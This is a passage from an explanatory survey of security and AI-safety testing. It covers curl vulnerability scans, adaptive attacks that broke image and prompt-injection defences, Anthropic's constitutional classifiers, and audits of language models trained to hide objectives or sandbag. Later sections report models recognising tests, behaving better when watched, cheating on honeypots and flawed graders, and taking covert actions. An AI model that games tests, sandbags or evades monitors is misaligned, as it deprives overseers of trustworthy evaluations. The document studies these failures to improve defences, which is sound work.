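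Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he allowed that it might do better on other code. The report credited the low count to curl's years of fuzzing and auditing, and to defences such as strict limits on the size of every buffer. Both explanations were reasonable, and the low count alone wasn't enough to tell which was right.

But Stenberg did not think the search was over, and more reports arrived while he was drafting the post. AISLE (2026), a security company that sells a competing tool, says the post set off a wave of searches. In June, curl disclosed 18 vulnerabilities with a single release, a record for the project. One was a fault in how curl reuses connections, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* traced to March 2001. Stenberg (2026) announced ten more in September and 22 in October.

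At least five of these were memory-safety flaws that were already in curl before the May scan, according to the project's records for June, September and October.

| Where the flaw was | Type | In curl since | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP wildcard listings | Use-after-free | 2010 | October |
| HTTP/2 server push | Use-after-free | 2015 | September |
| WebSocket uploads with GnuTLS | Buffer over-read | 2022 | October |
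| HTTP/2 stream dependencies | Use-after-free | 2023 | June |
| Pausing a transfer in a callback | Use-after-free | 2025 | June |

In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released, and in a buffer over-read, it reads past the end of a reserved block. The Mythos report had listed HTTP/2, FTP at "full depth" and connection reuse among the areas it covered. Covering code by reading it therefore has the same weakness as covering it by running it.

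The scan missed all five of these flaws, which gives a rough upper limit on its detection rate. With an independent 45% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all five only 5% of the time, so its detection rate for flaws like these was probably below 45%. However, all five were of low severity, and some need an application to use curl in a strange way. The scan may have been much better at finding serious flaws.

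The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Mythos, because its results came from a single scan, while the later reports came from many people using many tools over several months. Earlier finds helped those people too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that every time curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers have their AI models look for similar mistakes nearby.

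Curl's record looks much better when judged by severity. Of the 50 vulnerabilities published with the June, September and October releases, only one was high severity, a use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with the company's new OSS Scanner. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg explains that a malicious server could use it to run code on the victim's machine. The server has to pause an upload, send part of a response and then reset the transfer. The application has to free its record of the transfer before it shuts down the part of curl that manages all its transfers. The attacker also needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular memory layout, and Stenberg thinks a failed attempt would most likely crash the program. A fuzzing harness that always makes the same calls in the same order could run for decades without producing the sequence that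 triggers this bug.

So in May, the evidence supported the claim that serious flaws in curl were rare and hard to find, but not that curl had no memory-safety flaws, even though the report gave the number as zero. The first claim still holds after several more months of searching by people with better tools, with one serious exception.

The reports continued in November, when OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the project confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the last report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because curl's maintainers had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

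## Machine-learning defences that passed until the attacks were adapted

FFmpeg's flaw survived years of fuzzing because the fuzzers got no signal when they were getting closer to it. Machine-learning defences can defeat standard attacks in the same way, and some were deliberately designed to. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly retested published defences that had good test records, using attacks designed for each one, and few of the defences have held up.

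The earliest of these re-tests concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a cat may look unchanged to a person, but an image classifier labels it a dog. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works.

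### How a defence can block an attack without being robust

The standard attack on an image classifier uses the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change small enough that the picture looks the same.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of ten levels before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push a pixel into the next level, so images that fool the classifier may still exist within the limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel, even though the attack fails to find them.

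Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. Randomness in the defence or a very long chain of calculations can also cause it. They developed an attack for each cause and examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof that it would. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

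| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into coarse steps), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with an image-generating model) | 46% | 9% |

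The paper that introduced the random resizing defence described a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and it succeeded every time.

The two defences that held both used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks as well as ordinary images. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack, which is far from secure but consistent with its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered that accuracy to 30%, although it had seemed to make the defence much stronger.

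### Warning signs of a weak attack

An evaluator can often tell that an attack is too weak without building a better one. Attackers with more information, time or freedom can ignore the advantage, so they should never do worse than attackers with less. If they do, something is wrong with the attack's search. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, most of which follow from this reasoning.

1. An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many. The longer attack could make the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck where every small change looks unhelpful.
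2. Attackers who can't see inside the model do better than attackers who can. Those with access could have used the same attack, so the gradient they relied on must be misleading them.
3. The attack sometimes fails even with unlimited changes to the input. An attacker who may change anything can replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and no classifier should still answer "cat". The true success rate is therefore 100%, and any shortfall comes from the attack.
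4. Random guessing finds failures that the gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 random changes is a very poor way to search, so an attack that uses the gradient properly should have found those failures first.
5. Allowing much larger changes doesn't increase the success rate. Every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, along with many new ones.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images made to fool a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access to the model, had reduced it only to 80%. Comparing the two results was enough to show that 80% was too high, because an attacker with full access could also have used those images.

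When no attack has succeeded, the third and fifth signs are the most useful, because the others require one attack to do better than another. The third also has a known right answer, as did Mayo's check of her scales with one-pound books. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not reveal every case, so an attack that shows none of them may still be weak.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

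The obvious remedy was to test every defence with an adaptive attack. Almost no designers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had used attacks that maximised a poorly chosen score, so even the highest-scoring image might not have fooled the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, which also made it easier to see why an attempt had failed. No single attack would have worked against all 13 defences.

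"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" covers 13 defences chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample, but it reports on every defence initially selected. One of them deliberately hid the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why that doesn't work. A report that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" is little evidence of the tests' detection rate unless it also explains how the testers adapted the attacks.

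### Re-tests of language-model defences

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing of these defences had become worse than testing of image defences ten years earlier. Designers often used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or a general-purpose attack run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They used automated methods and a competition with over 500 human participants, and checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't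 merely fooled the grader.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
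| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A low success rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence of robustness, because defences that fail almost completely against adapted attacks can also achieve it.

Human participants as a group still outperformed automated search, succeeding 100% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant could beat the program.

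Other re-tests had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they examined, with success rates above 50%. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), another team made three changes to an attack from the original Circuit Breakers evaluation, and the modified attack broke both released versions of the defence every time.

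A few defences have done better in 2026, mostly by not relying on the language model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Only one leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks. It used a filter in ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it. The rule of three doesn't apply here because the attacks built on one another, but they are much better evidence than 15,000 old prompts.

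*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results for another defence outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after. The stated sample size is only three, so the drop may be chance. It could also mean that the adaptive attack was weak, since an attacker who knows more about the defence shouldn't do worse.

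### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

People have spent thousands of hours testing Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks. One classifier checks what users send to Claude and another checks its replies. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field.

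In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 active red-teamers spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six.

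The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help with most of the steps, but the record was clean only for jailbreaks of that kind. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a system that refused everything would have had a perfect record.

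Many of the attacks would have failed without any defence, which is similar to the third warning sign. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts on a helpful-only model and got harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because people had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, the figure was 0.5%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that could have worked, but the 84% of prompts that failed without them provided no evidence of how well they work.

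In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), updated after the trial, reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

| | Bounty programme | Public trial |
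|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, from the public |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The classifiers had probably changed too. Anthropic had trained an updated version on chemical weapons, the subject of the trial, and this version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Either the less cautious classifiers or the faster feedback might explain the break. Anthropic notes that real attackers would have no such grader, and that it could normally update the classifiers in response to an attack, which it didn't do during the trial.

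Chance could also explain much of the difference. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The bounty programme could therefore have found none even if one more week of testing would have broken the system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in further testing, some attackers hid their requests from the first classifier and others disguised the answers so that the second couldn't recognise them. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier" that checks each reply together with the request, then developed two systems based on it that need less computation. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions.

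| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The two-stage system's count of zero universal jailbreaks was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The production system's clean record may be misleading too, since it comes from an estimated 1,736 hours of the same kind of bounty testing. The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but if its true rate were the same as the two-stage system's, 198,000 queries would still turn up one or none about 48% of the time.

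These results still show that the defence makes jailbreaks slow to find. The four universal jailbreaks for the earlier pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the red-teamers' estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

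### How success grows with the number of tries

An attacker needs only one success and can usually try again. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In a November 2026 competition reported by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

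| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first model is clearly harder to break, but both would probably fail at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and some people are much better at breaking models than others. Gray Swan counted 4,508 red-teamers, who succeeded in 2.8% of their attempts, but only 1,179 of them ever broke a model.

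The average success rate also doesn't show how much requests differ in their chance of success. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests on the first try. If it always answers the same 20% and never the rest, repeating the requests gets no more answers. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, ten tries will get an answer to about 89% of them.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied Llama 2's settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The attack success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. The added randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before.

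They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, so repeated tries might explain much of the success credited to those methods.

In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated attack succeeded within ten tries for all 50 harmful behaviours on one model and 96% of them on another, so doubling the number of tries added little. The attack needed more tries on more robust models, so an evaluator who stops at ten may miss many of the harmful behaviours it could elicit from them.

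### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods failed the first condition. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second had only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

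The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful. One of the 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the relevant company policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

It also fails if the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first model but counts 30% of the failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the successes on the second and counts 16% of the failures as successes, it will report 46%. The models would appear to differ in safety only because the judge's errors differ. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, as with Angell and colleagues'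 10,000 answers per request.

The argument does not undermine the re-tests' main result, because one genuine break is enough to show that a defence can fail. But it does affect how to interpret the size of the increase in attack success. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, but they changed the number of tries and the feedback as well as the design of the attack, so the two figures don't show how much each change contributed.

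### The objection that an unlimited attacker proves too much

If each try has a probability p above zero of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, approaches 1 as K grows. An attacker with unlimited tries would therefore eventually break almost any model, however good its defence. A test that allowed unlimited tries would fail acceptable models as well as unsafe ones, so the test couldn't be used to tell them apart.

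Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some security, as in cryptography, depends on how much computation an attack needs, but argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs shouldn't count as secure in that sense. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a model more robust.

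The objection is right, though, when the aim is to compare defences. Lengthening an attack from one second to ten is trivial, but lengthening it from ten minutes to 100 hours could stop many attackers. Several researchers now measure this added effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate counts a break on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, and proposes giving less credit for breaks that take more effort. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent on each harmful behaviour by the success rate, then compares the result with that for an undefended model. If attackers use an average of 50 queries per behaviour and succeed 20% of the time, each success takes 250 queries. If the undefended model takes two queries per success, the defence has increased the effort 125 times.

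This measure is undefined for a clean record, because it would require dividing by zero. The tester then knows only that these attackers failed with the budget they had. The cost also depends on who is attacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports separate costs of universal jailbreaks for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and one who runs the full test on every candidate. A high cost measured with unskilled attackers may not hold against skilled ones, just as a low success rate measured with old prompts may not hold against new ones.

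A realistic limit on attempts therefore has to depend on the attackers a developer expects. A company that runs its own model can limit the number of tries by watching for repeated attempts and banning accounts. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights, so a test that stops after a hundred tries would be a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker.

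## Measuring what the tests miss by planting known faults

The helpful-only model on which Anthropic tried its red-teamers' prompts served as a positive control, a system known to have the fault. Testers can use such a system to measure how well their tests detect it. Medical laboratories do the same when they run a sample from an infected patient alongside the unknown ones. If the known sample comes out negative, nobody should trust the other negatives. Software engineers began planting faults for this purpose in the 1970s, and AI researchers now train models to misbehave so that auditors can try to detect the misbehavior.

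### Error seeding

In error seeding, one person adds faults to a program and another tests it without knowing where they are. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in the early 1970s. If a colleague plants 20 faults and the tests find 8, the estimated detection rate is 40%, so the tests would miss a real fault about 60% of the time.

Mills also used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If the same tests found six real faults, a 40% detection rate suggests about 15 in all, with nine still in the program. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the share of tagged fish in a new catch. When the tests have found no real faults, though, this estimate is zero whether the tests are good or bad. Putting the detection rate into Bayes' theorem is then more useful. The table assumes a 50% chance beforehand that the program contains exactly one real fault,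 and that the tests raise no false alarms.

| Planted faults found (of 20) | Estimated detection rate (95% interval) | Chance of a real fault after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% (1–32%) | 47% (41–50%) |
| 8 | 40% (19–64%) | 38% (26–45%) |
| 14 | 70% (46–88%) | 23% (11–35%) |
| 20 | 100% (83–100%) | 0% (0–14%) |

The intervals are wide because 20 faults is a small sample. Even testers who find all 20 can't rule out a detection rate as low as 83%. To show with 95% confidence that their tests catch at least 95% of such faults, they would have to plant 59 and find every one, which is another application of the rule of three.

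Planted faults can also show whether repeating the tests is worthwhile. If each round independently finds a random 40% of the faults, three rounds miss about 22% of them. If every round finds the same 40%, three rounds still miss 60%. Three clean rounds on the real program would look the same in both cases.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool makes hundreds of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It then runs the existing tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

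For example, a shop's checkout program might allow a sale if the customer's age is at least 18. A mutant allows it only if the age is more than 18. Tests with customers aged 12 and 40 give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives. Those two tests run every line of the rule, but the developer can learn from the surviving mutant that no test uses a customer aged exactly 18.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them. Including them in the score makes the tests look worse than they are. AI researchers have a similar problem when they try to train a behaviour into a model and the model doesn't learn it. They need to check that the model has the behaviour before blaming the auditors for missing it.

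### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main weakness of both methods is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The people who plant faults and the testers who look for them are both limited to faults they can think of. The real faults still in a program have also survived everything its developers did to remove them. Fuzzers might find 95 of 100 simple memory errors planted in FFmpeg's video decoder and still miss the flaw that appears only when a frame has 65,536 slices.

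In 2014, René Just and colleagues used 357 real faults from five open-source programs to test whether mutants, which are small faults planted in code, can stand in for real ones. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17% had no useful counterpart among mutants, in some cases because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm, which no small change to a line would imitate.

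Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. In 2005, James Andrews and colleagues found this for faults planted by hand in one widely used set of programs, while automatically generated mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults. A detection rate measured on planted faults may therefore be too high or too low. Software engineers can check it against their large archives of real bugs, but AI auditors have no comparable archive of models with confirmed hidden goals.

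### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reported an early test of this kind on a language model. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. First they gave it invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in those graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that they had left out of this training. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective.

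Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

That result was encouraging for auditors with full access, but the sample is small. Three successes out of three rule out only detection rates below about 37%, and all three involved the same model. The game also did not test auditors on a model without a sinister objective, so it could not show how often they would wrongly report one.

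### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set, with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained each into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in four ways. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from invented documents describing the behaviour. The team then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods. They checked that every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama.

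The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and they ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
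| A helper model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool's 58% success rate is an average of two very different results. The tool found about 85% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. Each training method produced the same number of models, so it must have found about 31% of the behaviours learned from example conversations. An evaluator who planted faults only with documents would have measured a success rate nearly three times as high as one who used only example conversations.

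Detection rates also varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the Petri transcripts were added, the animal welfare figure fell to 37 and the deference figure rose to 41. A test with a worse average can therefore be better at finding a particular fault, and an overall detection rate is a poor guide to which faults a clean audit has ruled out.

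All 56 models had a planted fault, and the agent had to name ten suspicious behaviours for each, so it would have named ten for a sound model too. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent found a planted fault, but the study did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Auditing for deliberate underperformance

A model could pass a dangerous-capability test by hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators at the UK government's AI Security Institute could detect it, and included models that were not sandbagging.

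A red team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. With the password, each had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task, to prove it had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

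The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models. Its only clean result was for the other sandbagger.

The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than chance. The red team's effort mattered a good deal. In a trial game where it made only a token attempt to win, similar methods mostly worked, although one sandbagger still went undetected. The hardest sandbaggers to spot were those trained to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, because their mistakes looked genuine.

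Training the models worked much better for restoring hidden ability than for proving that a model had been hiding it. A single correct demonstration of the task brought both sandbaggers up to full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, which caused false alarms. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to settle whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training before capability tests. Demonstrations of a different task did not work, however, and the researchers warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. They also decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one blue team.

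### Why evaluation awareness weakens a positive control

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make a positive control misleading, because a model with a planted fault may misbehave during the test while a model with a real fault recognises the test and behaves well.

Suppose a planted model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios testers give it. Testers who run 50 independent scenarios have a 99.5% chance of seeing this at least once. Now suppose a real model has the same tendency but recognises 98% of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.2% of scenarios, so testers running 50 have about a 10% chance of catching it. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would be 92%. Moderate awareness therefore only slightly lowers the chance that a large test will catch the misbehaviour, provided that the scenarios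 a model takes for real are ones in which it would misbehave.

Most planted models don't imitate a model that recognises tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to show a behaviour. They used Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024 and is probably worse at spotting tests than the models auditors most need to check. The models with passwords are closer to the real problem because they underperform in any test that lacks the password, much as a model would if it recognised every test.

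### How models respond to being tested

A model can become more aware that it is being tested without anyone training it to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training, before any safety training. None of the training tasks concerned alignment, but the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

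Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test for sandbagging, reasoning about graders and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

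To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers behind a 2025 study of scheming described such an experiment. Removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning made it act covertly more often, and inserting them made it do so less often. OpenAI had reported that its anti-scheming training cut covert actions about thirtyfold, and acknowledged that awareness of the tests might explain some of the drop. Anthropic ran a related check on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

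A small experiment from November 2026 shows how quickly a control can go out of date. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. Anyone using the older model as the control would have concluded that it hardly matters whether a model knows about the test. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single honeypot. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, though it had hardly cheated in most of the honeypots.

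Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by having an AI investigator examine a model's internal activations during automated audits. In 43% of the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a clean audit.

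Chinese models can also detect when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

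Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

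These results are compatible with peralice's, because the line added in that experiment described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which gave away much of its purpose. The danger is that a model with a clean record has correctly guessed what the testers are looking for, which can't be detected by asking only whether it knows it is being tested.

### Making tests more realistic

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI treats evaluation awareness as a question of whether the fixed evaluations predict behaviour outside the test, and lists deployment simulation as one way to observe more natural behaviour.

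*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one. OpenAI removes identifying details and keeps the beginning of each conversation, which may include several messages from both sides. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the realistic context seems to make the model significantly less aware that it is being tested.

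This also removes much of the mismatch between test prompts and real ones, although users may bring new kinds of request to a new model. OpenAI accepts that the method covers only risks above a certain prevalence. For rarer risks, OpenAI still needs tests designed to provoke them, which are easier to recognise as tests.

### Redwood Research's argument about scheming

Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Its *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that even an extensive search for bad behaviour can't show with much confidence that a model isn't scheming, which means deliberately trying to undermine the measures meant to keep it safe.

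Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is a schemer, and the developer wants no more than a 1% chance of deploying one. Its tests must then block 95% of schemers. If they also block 10% of innocent models, a clean result must be 18 times as likely from an innocent model as from a schemer (0.90 divided by 0.05). A method that gives the right answer 90% of the time achieves a ratio of only 9. Redwood Research thinks red-teaming might achieve a ratio of 2 and is unlikely to reach 10.

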